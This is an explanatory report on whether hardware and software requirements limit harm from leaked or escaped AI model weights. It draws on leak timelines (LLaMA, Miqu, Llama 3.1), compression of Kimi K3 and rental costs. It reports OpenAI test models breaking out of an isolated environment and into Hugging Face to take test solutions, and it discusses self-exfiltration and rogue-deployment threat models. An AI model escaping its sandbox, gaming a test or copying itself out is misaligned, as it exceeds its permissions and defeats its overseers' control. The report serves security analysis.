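# Environment dependence as a limit on harm from leaked or escaped AI models

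## What a model needs in order to run

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that are set during training and that the developer keeps as files. Anyone with access to the files can copy them, and a model is leaked when someone takes or publishes them without the developer's consent. To produce even one word, the model also needs memory to hold the weights, chips to do the arithmetic and software that specifies which arithmetic to do. Environment dependence is the degree to which a model becomes less useful outside the hardware and software its developer built it for.

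The requirements for running a model matter because most of a developer's safeguards do not apply once someone else has the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has the files can avoid these controls and train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how developers could protect their weights. It concluded that abuse without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible" after a theft, and requires only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that exists before training begins.

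The two prerequisites cover several pieces of software and a good deal of know-how, each of which is a dependency. This report examines the idea that these dependencies might make leaked or escaped weights less useful to whoever ends up with them. Some of this effect might be a by-product of how companies build large models, and developers might also be able to add to it on purpose.

### From weights to words

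Running a trained model is called inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as a series of mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication, that combine the user's input with numbers called weights. The model's architecture is essentially the order and layout of those operations. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights.

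When a user types a question, a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words (RAND gives about four tokens for every three words), and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The inference stack, the software that loads the weights onto chips and computes the outputs, passes those numbers through the model and gets back a score for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. In the simplest arrangement, a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand rounds, and each round uses all the weights again, so they need to sit in fast memory close to the chips. A machine that fetched them from a disk every time would still work, but too slowly for most people.

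The memory a model needs depends on the number of weights and the number of bits in each. A trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up two terabytes, not counting working space. One chip usually holds far less than that, so the inference stack has to divide the model among many chips and pass intermediate results between them.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a trillion weights fill half a terabyte. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on the model and the method. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes quantisation as a way to fit models onto less powerful hardware. Willison had just used it to run Meta's leaked LLaMA model on a laptop.

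A mixture of experts mainly reduces the amount of arithmetic. The developer divides much of the model into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The calculation for that token uses only part of the weights, known as the active parameters. This hardly reduces the memory needed, because the router may select different experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory.

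Chips support different number formats. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues compared ten AI chips in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) and found that only two had built-in support for 4-bit integers, while Tesla's chip used its own versions of the 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats. Software can imitate a missing format, but the chip then often performs orders of magnitude fewer operations per watt. Even standard 32-bit arithmetic can give different results on different hardware. Porting a model means making it run correctly on a different chip or inference stack, which includes handling these mismatches.

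The tokeniser and the prompt format take up almost no space, but a model won't work properly without them. With the wrong tokeniser, the numbers the model takes in and produces stand for the wrong pieces of text, and the output is gibberish. The prompt format matters because developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Without those markers, the model will usually still produce fluent text, but it may answer badly or continue the user's question instead of answering it, and whoever is running it may conclude that the model itself is poor.

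An agent also needs scaffolding. A language model only produces text, and scaffolding is the program around it that turns some of that text into action. The program runs a command the model has written, returns the result as new input, keeps notes and repeats, perhaps thousands of times.

The weights are a single digital object, but a developer's algorithmic know-how is spread across source code, documentation, communications, experimental systems and human expertise, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Someone who stole only the weights might therefore have a lot to rebuild. But RAND's 2024 study gives good reasons not to rely on this. An architecture is so small compared with the weights that an engineer can memorize it, many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Secrecy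 about the architecture is therefore probably among the weakest of the dependencies.

### Leaked models, escaped models and agents that never left

Discussions of AI models "getting out" run together three events, and environment dependence bears on only two of them.

People can steal a model's weights. In early October 2026, intruders breached Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. For a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Customers' incomplete models are worth much less to an attacker than a frontier model, but the case shows that attackers can look for models at hosting companies as well as at the companies that develop them.

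A model could also copy its own weights out. It is an escaped model if its own actions lead to it running on computers that its developer does not control. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, a forum post on an argument by an AI safety researcher, says this could start because the model does not follow its developer's intent that it stay put, or because a person inside or outside the company instructs it to leave. Either way, the escape is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and finding every one is so hard. This is a large part of the case for taking environment dependence seriously. Most security measures work before the weights are copied, and the limits that remain afterwards have to come largely from what the copy needs in order to run. For example, a copy in a storage account does nothing without chips to run on.

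In the third event, an agent acts on outside systems while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to take the solutions to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions over five days and stresses that tools, permissions and network paths contributed alongside the model.

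Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models "escaped their sandbox", which is true in the looser sense that their actions reached other people's computers. OpenAI's account mentions stolen credentials and test solutions but not copied weights. The company later deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype that had taken part.

Environment dependence does not limit an agent whose weights stay on its developer's systems, because the developer supplies all the memory, chips and software it needs. Binding the weights to OpenAI's own hardware would not have slowed the intrusion into Hugging Face at all. The developer can, however, switch such an agent off.

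Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses "rogue deployment" for any running of a model without the developer's safety measures. Its *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* makes a similar distinction between external deployments, on hardware the developer does not control, and internal ones, in the developer's own data centre. External ones might be much easier to prevent, since a cap on uploads could be enough to catch the weights on their way out, but internal ones are easier to end because the developer knows where the machines are. Redwood also points out that hackers who fail to get the weights out could run the model inside the data centre and use it remotely.

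Criminals already hijack companies' access to language models through ordinary customer accounts, without needing the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports on this practice, known as "LLMJacking". Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. If developers managed to make weights hard to run elsewhere, some attackers would presumably try to steal access instead.

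### Accidental and deliberate dependencies

Some dependencies exist because large models are hard to run, not because anyone designed them to hinder thieves. A frontier model is large, may rely on an inference stack that only its developer uses, and may use number formats suited to one family of chips. The developer also has to pay for the memory and chips, so it has a commercial reason to make the model smaller, cheaper and easier to move. These accidental dependencies can therefore shrink without anyone deciding to weaken security.

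Much of what people know about accidental dependencies comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The newsletter issue *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Hugging Face used one of these, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct the July break-in. Developers who want people to use their models normally also publish the tokeniser, the prompt format and working code, but a thief may get none of these. Evidence from open-weight models therefore probably makes a stolen model look somewhat easier to run than it would be.

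Developers can also add dependencies on purpose, through methods known as hardware binding, which are meant to make weights usable only on approved chips. One method is to encrypt the weights in storage, as OpenAI did with its prototype, so that a thief without the key has a useless file. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that inference needs full access to the weights, and that computing on data while it stays encrypted is not yet practical at this scale. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the usual proposal is to decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a region of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an insecure backup of the weights may defeat this protection.

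The other method is a hardware lock, which changes the weights themselves. Clifford and colleagues distinguish soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on unapproved hardware, from hard locks, which stop it from working there. They say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and suitable access could get around them.

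A dependency that the developer adds deliberately, such as encryption of the weights, can hinder everyone else far more than it hinders the developer, whereas a model's size hinders the developer and a thief alike. But a deliberate dependency may fail all at once. A thief who has obtained a readable copy of encrypted weights can pass it on, and the recipients have no encryption to break. The size of the weights remains an obstacle however many times they are copied.

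### Who holds the weights, and what would stop them

A dependency that stops one holder may not trouble another. RAND sorts attackers into five levels by their resources and capabilities. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, gives the range as running from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations. Those levels grade the ability to steal. The ability to run what someone has stolen is a different matter, and for that a coarser division into three will do:

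- An individual has a personal computer, a modest budget for renting chips, and spare time.
- A funded company or criminal group can rent or buy servers and pay skilled engineers for months. The attackers in the first Fireworks breach, whom Greig describes as a well-known and financially motivated group, are the kind of holder to picture, although their computing resources are not public.
- A state can call on data centres, chip specialists and years of patience. RAND also notes that states reuse the tools and infrastructure they have already built, so the marginal cost of one more cyber operation is far below the full cost of developing it. The same probably goes for running a stolen model on machines that a state already owns.

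The thief and the eventual holder may be different. A state that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, but all three kinds of holder can get a model from a public download site. In that case, the individual also benefits from any work the better-equipped holders publish.

A dependency is a real limit on a given holder if it imposes a lasting burden. If porting a model takes an engineer a week, that is an inconvenience, and nobody has to repeat the work if the engineer shares the result. But if the model needs a rack of server chips, the holder needs them for as long as they want to use it. That may be too expensive for an individual but a minor expense for a state. Whether environment dependence limits harm therefore has to be assessed for each dependency and each kind of holder.

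Expensive inference also limits some harms more than others, because it restricts how much a holder can do with a model. It hinders a fraud operation that needs millions of messages much more than someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question. Agents fall somewhere in between. Redwood Research considers a rogue deployment with as little as ten AI chips for one hour, and judges that even this would allow thousands of actions in sequence, which the model could use to look for a way to keep running longer.

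## How quickly leaked models ran elsewhere

Several AI models have leaked publicly, and people who got them running on their own machines posted the results. Those posts give dates and hardware, so they show roughly how long it took to get each model running outside its developer's environment. The best-documented case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. It leaked at the start of March 2023, and within ten days people had run versions of it on gaming graphics cards, laptops and a phone.

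### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, named 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B after the number of weights in billions. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case which researchers got the weights, and would license them only for non-commercial use. But Meta published the code for running the models, and had designed the models for researchers "who don't have access to large amounts of infrastructure". On the day of the release, Willison quoted the accompanying paper's claim that the 13B model "can be run on a single GPU" (one graphics chip).

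About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, a download that users share with one another. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, by vtqhtr413, quotes The Verge as dating the torrent to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the first post on Thursday evening, 2 March. The day counts below start from 3 March. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

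Downloading the files was the first obstacle, because they totalled 219 GB according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). An independent AI researcher interviewed by The Verge, shawwn (2023), expected the torrent to take more than 16 hours, but found that the leaker had accidentally included a working link to Meta's own server. The link delivered 220 megabytes a second, and shawwn was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. Meta closed the link less than two hours after shawwn publicised it. After that, shawwn spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service with free downloads. Meta also sent takedown requests to websites, but the torrent stayed up.

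Anyone with a suitable Nvidia chip could run LLaMA with Meta's own code, and shawwn thought that getting from the torrent to generated text took "very little expertise". But the text was often bad, and for several days the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was a poor model. Shawwn blamed the default settings that controlled how the model chose each token, especially the lack of any penalty for repetition. Shawwn judged that with better settings the output was close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier large model. Missing know-how therefore made a working model look broken until one person recognised the problem, fixed it and told everyone else.

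Memory was the next obstacle. On 4 March a user reported loading the 7B model into about 22 GB of graphics memory, more than most gaming cards have. Analytics India Magazine reported that people used quantisation software that weekend to fit it onto a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. jorahn's *llama-int8* describes one such adaptation, which stored the weights at 8 bits and needed about 8.4 GB for the 7B model and 15.5 GB for the 13B. By 6 March, shawwn had told The Verge that the 65B model would run on one A100, a server chip that cost about $2 an hour to rent.

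Almost all of this still relied on Nvidia hardware. Willison noted in 2026 that Meta's release had required Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, along with two other software packages. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, removed that requirement by publishing llama.cpp, a new inference stack in plain C and C++ that ran LLaMA on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight. In his notes to the first version, Gerganov wrote that he had "hacked" it in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. He had a head start because he had already written a similar port of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.

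At first, the port, *llama.cpp* (Gerganov, 2023), handled only the 7B model, and its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. Gerganov suspected mistakes in his tokeniser and did not know how much the quantisation had hurt quality. By the end of the night, he had also posted a notice about a bug that produced garbage output, along with the fix.

Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop that evening and the 13B model by the next morning. His notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, show that he first had to convert the files, which shrank the 7B model from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. *llama.cpp 65B run* (zitterbewegung, 2023), posted on 12 March, is a log of the largest model running in 41 GB of memory. According to the original post's title, preserved in a copy by manniru (2023), the machine was an M1 MacBook Pro. The settings in the log include a repetition penalty.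 Six days earlier, shawwn had complained that this feature was missing.

| Date (days after torrent) | Model | Machine | Speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March (1) | 7B | Graphics card, about 22 GB in use | Not given | gHacks |
| 4–5 March (1–2) | 7B | Ryzen 7900X desktop processor | Several words a second | Analytics India Magazine |
| 10 March (7) | 7B | Mac with an Apple chip | 18 tokens a second | *llama.cpp* |
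| 11 March (8) | 13B | M2 MacBook Pro, 64 GB | Not given | Willison |
| 12 March (9) | 65B | M1 MacBook Pro, 64 GB | 1.8 tokens a second | zitterbewegung |
| 12 March (9) | 7B | Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | One token every 10 seconds | Willison |
| 13 March (10) | 7B | Pixel 6 phone | One token every 26 seconds | Willison |

At the speeds in the table, the 65B model on the laptop takes a little over a minute to write a 100-word answer. The 7B model takes 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi (a small hobbyist computer) and nearly an hour on the phone. It runs on both devices, but so slowly that hardly anyone would want to use it there.

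The table also helps separate the effects of software and memory. The first version of llama.cpp could not run the larger models because Gerganov had not yet worked out how to merge the separate files they came in. That problem lasted about a day. The 65B model still needed 41 GB of memory, which restricted it to unusually well-equipped laptops.

Even when LLaMA ran properly, it was not yet a chatbot, because Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. Users had to phrase each request as the beginning of a text for the model to continue. Willison found this much harder than giving instructions, and at first he could not get the model to produce a summary. Researchers at Stanford soon trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions, though *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they held back its weights while they talked to Meta. The same article describes how Alfredo Ortega, a software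 engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot from the 13B model, which people prompted into producing hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, so Meta's restrictions might not have prevented this misuse even if the weights had never leaked.

### NovelAI, October 2022

An earlier leak came from NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images. In early October 2022, NovelAI announced that some of its software and source code had leaked. The leak also included its image generator, a version of the Stable Diffusion model that Stability AI had published that August. In a takedown notice that GitHub published at the end of November, NovelAI's developer, Anlatan (2022), complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" and part of its backend infrastructure.

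A thief with NovelAI's files had nearly everything needed to run its model. A popular free program for running Stable Diffusion models was also available, and its main developer, known as AUTOMATIC, soon added support for hypernetworks, small add-on networks that NovelAI used with its model. *新闻* ("News"), a community log on novelai.dev, records that this made the program compatible with the leaked files. Stability AI's founder accused AUTOMATIC of stealing code. AUTOMATIC denied it and said the function came from older open-source work.

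According to the log, by 10 October the program would start on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. A day later, a new setting made its images close to those of the official service. The log doesn't record which model the tester had loaded on the small card. But Anlatan's notice lists 23 further copies of the offending repository, all with "lowvram" in their names, which suggests that people were adapting the leaked model to cards with little memory.

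The leak of NovelAI's image generator is a poor guide to how quickly a leaked language model would run elsewhere. Image models of that period were much smaller than language models, as Willison pointed out in 2023, and people were already generating pictures on their own hardware before the leak.

### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the upload page listed the prompt format as the same one used by Mistral, a French AI company, so users didn't have to guess it. People began testing the model and posting scores. The Decoder reported that in most of these tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published.

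Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024). He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly". The leaked version was watermarked, which may help a company trace a leak but does not stop the model from running.

There are no signs that any code leaked with the model, and none was needed because Llama 2's architecture was already familiar and software for it was widely available. Mistral had also quantised the weights before the customer received them. At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take up about 35 GB, which would fit on the laptop that ran LLaMA 65B. By the time Mensch commented, somebody had converted the files back into an unquantised format. The conversion could not restore the lost accuracy, but it made the model easier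 to train further. Outsiders therefore had the model working within three days, with hardly any porting to do.

### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Llama 3.1 405B was by far the largest of the four models, and there is the least evidence about its leak. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* reports that word of a leak on 4chan spread early on 23 July 2024, and that the files totalled about 764 GB. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives almost 820 GB, which is the same size in decimal rather than binary units, and about what 405 billion weights should occupy at 16 bits each. Both accounts trace the files to a Hugging Face repository. NewBeeNLP thinks the repository's owner failed to make it private in time.

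Meta officially published the model on 23 July, so the leak gave people a head start of perhaps a day. Longport said anyone could download the leaked files quickly, but they would not run on ordinary graphics chips. No documented run from before the release has turned up. This may be because hardly anyone had the hardware, or only because the official version came out before anyone finished setting up the leaked one. The release also made the model easier to run by including a version with reduced numerical precision, which Willison noted fitted on a single server.

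Stable Diffusion may have leaked in a similar way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model reportedly appeared on 4chan before its release in August 2022. Leaks like these are weak evidence of how well environment dependence limits harm, because the developer has already packaged the model for the public and is about to supply anything missing.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

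Some prominent later leaks exposed things other than model weights. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a private key on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that for two months the key could have let anyone query language models that xAI had apparently customised for Musk's companies. The models would still have run on xAI's systems, so the episode belongs with cases of stolen access.

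In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes the release to a packaging error. The release included the scaffolding but not the underlying model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other languages, which kept it available despite takedowns.

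The October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI affected only incomplete versions of customers' models, so most of the evidence on how quickly outsiders can run leaked weights still comes from 2022 to 2024.

### Why these leaks are weak evidence about frontier models

The four leaks support a conclusion only about models that have a familiar architecture and available code, and that fit on hardware people already own. Environment dependence delays the use of such models by days at most. The LLaMA leak also shows that most holders need to do little work to get a model running. Gerganov wrote the port, and Willison and zitterbewegung only had to download it and convert some files.

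The leaked models were unusually easy to run, so a leading closed model would probably be harder. Meta had designed LLaMA for people with modest equipment. A frontier model could plausibly have a trillion weights, about 15 times as many as LLaMA 65B and more than 140 times as many as the 7B version that people ran on laptops and phones. Its architecture may also be unpublished, and then a thief who had only the weights could not start from public code as Gerganov did.

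The way these models leaked also made them easier to run elsewhere. LLaMA seems to have come from someone Meta had approved to download it, Miqu from a customer's employee, and Llama 3.1 from a repository set up before the release. All three were copies meant to run on other people's computers. The NovelAI leak looks more like a theft of internal files, since Anlatan says the original code was in a private repository, but the code leaked along with the weights. None of the four cases shows what happens when a thief takes only the weights of a model that its developer never meant anyone else to run.

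Public reports are also a biased sample of attempts to run leaked models. People who get a leaked model working tend to post about it, whereas people who fail often don't, and weights that nobody could run might attract no attention at all. This makes leaked models look easier to run than they are. The reports also leave out successes by the best-equipped thieves, such as states, which would have good reason to keep quiet whether or not they got a stolen model running.

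For all these reasons, the record probably understates how much a frontier model depends on its environment. Four cases are too few to estimate the size of the error, which probably differs between holders. Most of the people who ran LLaMA in the first ten days were hobbyists working in their spare time with software they were still writing. A funded group today could start with far more mature inference software and have AI do much of the programming, so it might port an unfamiliar model sooner than the hobbyists of 2023 could have. An individual would benefit from the same tools but would still need to obtain enough memory to run the model.

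Of the recorded cases, Llama 3.1 405B comes closest to testing how much a model's size matters. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second in overall ability among the 67 models Epoch was tracking when the model was released, so it was close to the frontier. Its developer had published the architecture and wanted people to use the model, but running it still required a server, while the smaller LLaMA models had needed only a laptop.

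## Memory and computing power as a barrier

Llama 3.1 405B needed a server because its weights did not fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Whether a computer can run a large model at a useful speed depends largely on how much memory it has and how fast its chips can read from that memory. Both are easy to estimate for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *Kimi K3*, a guide by Unsloth, which develops software for running models locally, lists benchmark scores close to those of that summer's leading closed models. A stolen model of the same size would need similar hardware.

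### Estimating memory and speed

The memory that a model's weights take up is roughly:

bytes of memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits each, so the formula gives 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB. The released files are larger, at about 1.56 TB, partly because Moonshot keeps the weights outside the experts at 16 bits and partly because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. *Kimi-K3-REAP55-GGUF*, prometheusAIR's notes to a heavily compressed version on Hugging Face, puts this at 28 GiB for a million tokens, which is small compared with the weights.

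For a single user, the speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the chips can read from memory each second. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, so for each token the chips read only its 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits each. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models for paying customers, calculates that a computer whose ordinary memory delivers 576 GB a second could produce at most about 11 tokens a second.

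That computer's real maximum speed is probably lower, because Featherless' calculation assumes 4 bits for every active parameter. Moonshot uses 16 bits for parameters outside the experts, and prometheusAIR's file sizes imply that these make up slightly more than half of the active parameters. The released model would then read nearly 140 GB per token, which lowers the maximum to about four tokens a second.

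Actual speeds are lower still. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, includes the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which requires the computer to read about 40 GB per token. A MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 GB a second could in theory generate up to 14 tokens a second, but it reaches 8 to 12. The same laptop runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 40 to 60 tokens a second. That model has more weights in total but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

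The speed formula covers one conversation at a time. A server that handles many conversations at once can read a weight from memory once and use it for several. Unsloth reports that Kimi K3 runs at about 20 tokens a second on Nvidia's B200 server chips, with a total throughput of more than 120 tokens a second across simultaneous conversations. A hosting company can therefore spread the cost of a server over many customers, while a thief with one task pays for the whole server and leaves most of its capacity idle.

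### How far people have compressed Kimi K3

Within weeks of Kimi K3's release, people had published much smaller versions of it. The table shows some of them. The bits per weight for Unsloth's versions are calculated from the file sizes.

| Version | Size | Bits per weight | Agreement with the full model | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | Identical | Moonshot |
| Quantised | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% | Unsloth |
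| Quantised | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% | Unsloth |
| Quantised | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% | Unsloth |
| Quantised, with 55% of experts removed | 343 GB (319 GiB) | 2.15 | Not given | prometheusAIR |

Agreement here means how often the compressed model and the full model rank the same token as the most likely to come next. It does not measure performance on any task, and many disagreements are harmless because different words can often continue a sentence equally well. But the smallest of Unsloth's versions in the table disagrees with the full model on about one token in five, and it has thousands of chances to make an error in a long piece of reasoning or code.

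Unsloth calls that 594 GB version "surprisingly usable", based on the agreement figure and a related measure of how well the model predicts text. Some other people's conversions of similar size were far worse. Featherless considers the 861 GB version the smallest that still behaves like Kimi K3. It says that anything smaller is so much worse at code and at using tools that the original's benchmark scores no longer mean much. Unsloth distributes the compressed files and Featherless sells access to the full model, so each has an interest in its own conclusion. Scores on long tasks would be better evidence than either company's opinion.

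prometheusAIR went further by pruning the model, which means deleting some of the weights outright. The maker ran about 264,000 tokens of sample text through Kimi K3, measured how much each expert contributed, and kept the best 400 of the 896 in each layer. A third of the sample was code, most of the rest was technical writing and records of tool use, and none of it was multilingual. The maker therefore expects the pruned model to be worse at other languages and at subjects far from the sample. It found hidden facts in long texts in all 15 trials, but the maker did not run any standard benchmarks.

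The pruned model ran on a single workstation with a 96 GB graphics card and 125 GiB of ordinary memory. The model did not fit in both combined, so the machine kept fetching experts from its disks and produced 0.32 to 0.48 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take about 35 to 52 minutes. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so even a short answer may require thousands of tokens.

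Pruning could matter more for a stolen model than these speeds suggest, because whoever prunes the model can choose which abilities to keep. According to prometheusAIR, the company Cerebras removed half the experts from a large coding model, and the model kept 97.6% of its coding ability. A thief who wanted a model only for hacking might accept heavy losses in its other abilities.

### Buying or renting the hardware

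The servers needed to run the released version of Kimi K3 cost about $740,000 in September 2026, according to Featherless, not including power, cooling, networking and an engineer's salary. That version needs twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, so in practice it takes two eight-chip servers at about $370,000 each. Unsloth's 861 GB version fits on one server.

Renting costs less at first. At the median price of $4.29 per chip per hour, running sixteen H200s continuously costs about $50,100 a month, and running eight costs about $25,000. Featherless uses these figures to sell its own service, so it has an incentive to make the alternatives look expensive. At the lowest price it lists, $3.00 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost about $35,000 a month.

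A thief could rent by the hour instead of by the month. Sixteen chips at the median price cost about $69 an hour, so five hours would cost less than $350. Copying the 1.56 TB of files would take about two of those hours at 220 megabytes a second, the speed shawwn got from Meta's server in 2023. Few individuals could afford to buy the chips, but many could afford to rent them for a few hours. They would still need a provider that accepts them as customers and the knowledge to set the model up.

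Unsloth says its 594 GB version can also run on a DGX Station, Nvidia's desktop machine for AI work, or on a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB of memory. It doesn't give prices for either setup, but these computers are expensive. They fit in an office, and their owner can keep using them without anyone's permission.

### The argument that running costs make theft less worthwhile

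Since late 2024, developers have improved many models by having them do more computing per request, usually by writing long chains of reasoning. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make securing weights less valuable. In his example, training stops at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while computing per request rises a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it at anything like the scale on which people use leading models would cost much more than the theft saved.

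Ord also gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computing per request improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in the computing used to train it. By this rule, a hundredfold increase per request is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in training computing, but the same chips can then handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Ryan Kidd similarly expected terrorist groups to struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from a stolen frontier model. If a state stole one, the country with the most chips and electricity might still have the advantage. Fewer actors could therefore use the model fully, which would reduce the danger that the least cautious of them does something the others would not.

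Kidd's example of a high running cost was OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 for one task on a test of visual puzzles. But Kidd also wrote that running costs were falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate $3,000 becomes $30 in two years. In the same post, Kidd pointed out a security disadvantage of models that rely on long reasoning instead of size. Their files may be smaller, so a limit on uploads from the data centre is less likely to stop them from getting out.

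Ord published a revised version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), in October 2025. It says the shift would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. The exception is someone who wants very good results on a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, and so does not need to run the model at scale. If extra computing improves the results, more models become good enough for that purpose, including weaker ones that are easier to obtain.

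The argument also depends on when the extra computing happens. In a comment on Kidd's post, the writer Gwern predicted that developers would do much of it before release. An expensive model would search for solutions to hard problems, and the developer would train the next model on those solutions so that it needed to search less. Anyone who stole the new model would benefit from computing the developer had already done. Ord also discusses this possibility and considers its effects on governance more ambiguous.

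So the argument is strongest for a thief who wants to compete with the developer by serving millions of users, and much weaker for one who needs the model for only a few tasks.

### Falling prices and the lag to consumer hardware

Running costs have kept falling since Ord and Kidd wrote. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by MIT researchers, found that the price of reaching a given score on various benchmarks falls about five- to tenfold each year. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the size of the drop varied a lot between tasks.

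More recent prices come from hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran on simulated networks. According to The Decoder, each test used 100 million tokens and cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, those two open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

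As AI gets cheaper to run, the holder of a stolen model benefits less than everyone else. The cheapest way to reach a given level of ability is often to use a newer model with a better design, but a stolen model keeps its original size. The holder can still benefit from better chips, software and compression, or train a smaller model on the stolen model's outputs. Lower rental prices for hardware would also help, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If that continues, rental prices might not fall much.

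The most capable models may also be getting harder to run, even as models of any given ability get cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* notes that much recent progress on benchmarks has required costlier models. The maximum memory in a MacBook Pro has been 128 GB since late 2023. The largest LLaMA model needed 41 GB after quantisation, so it fitted on a laptop, but even the pruned version of Kimi K3 is more than twice the size of the best laptop's memory.

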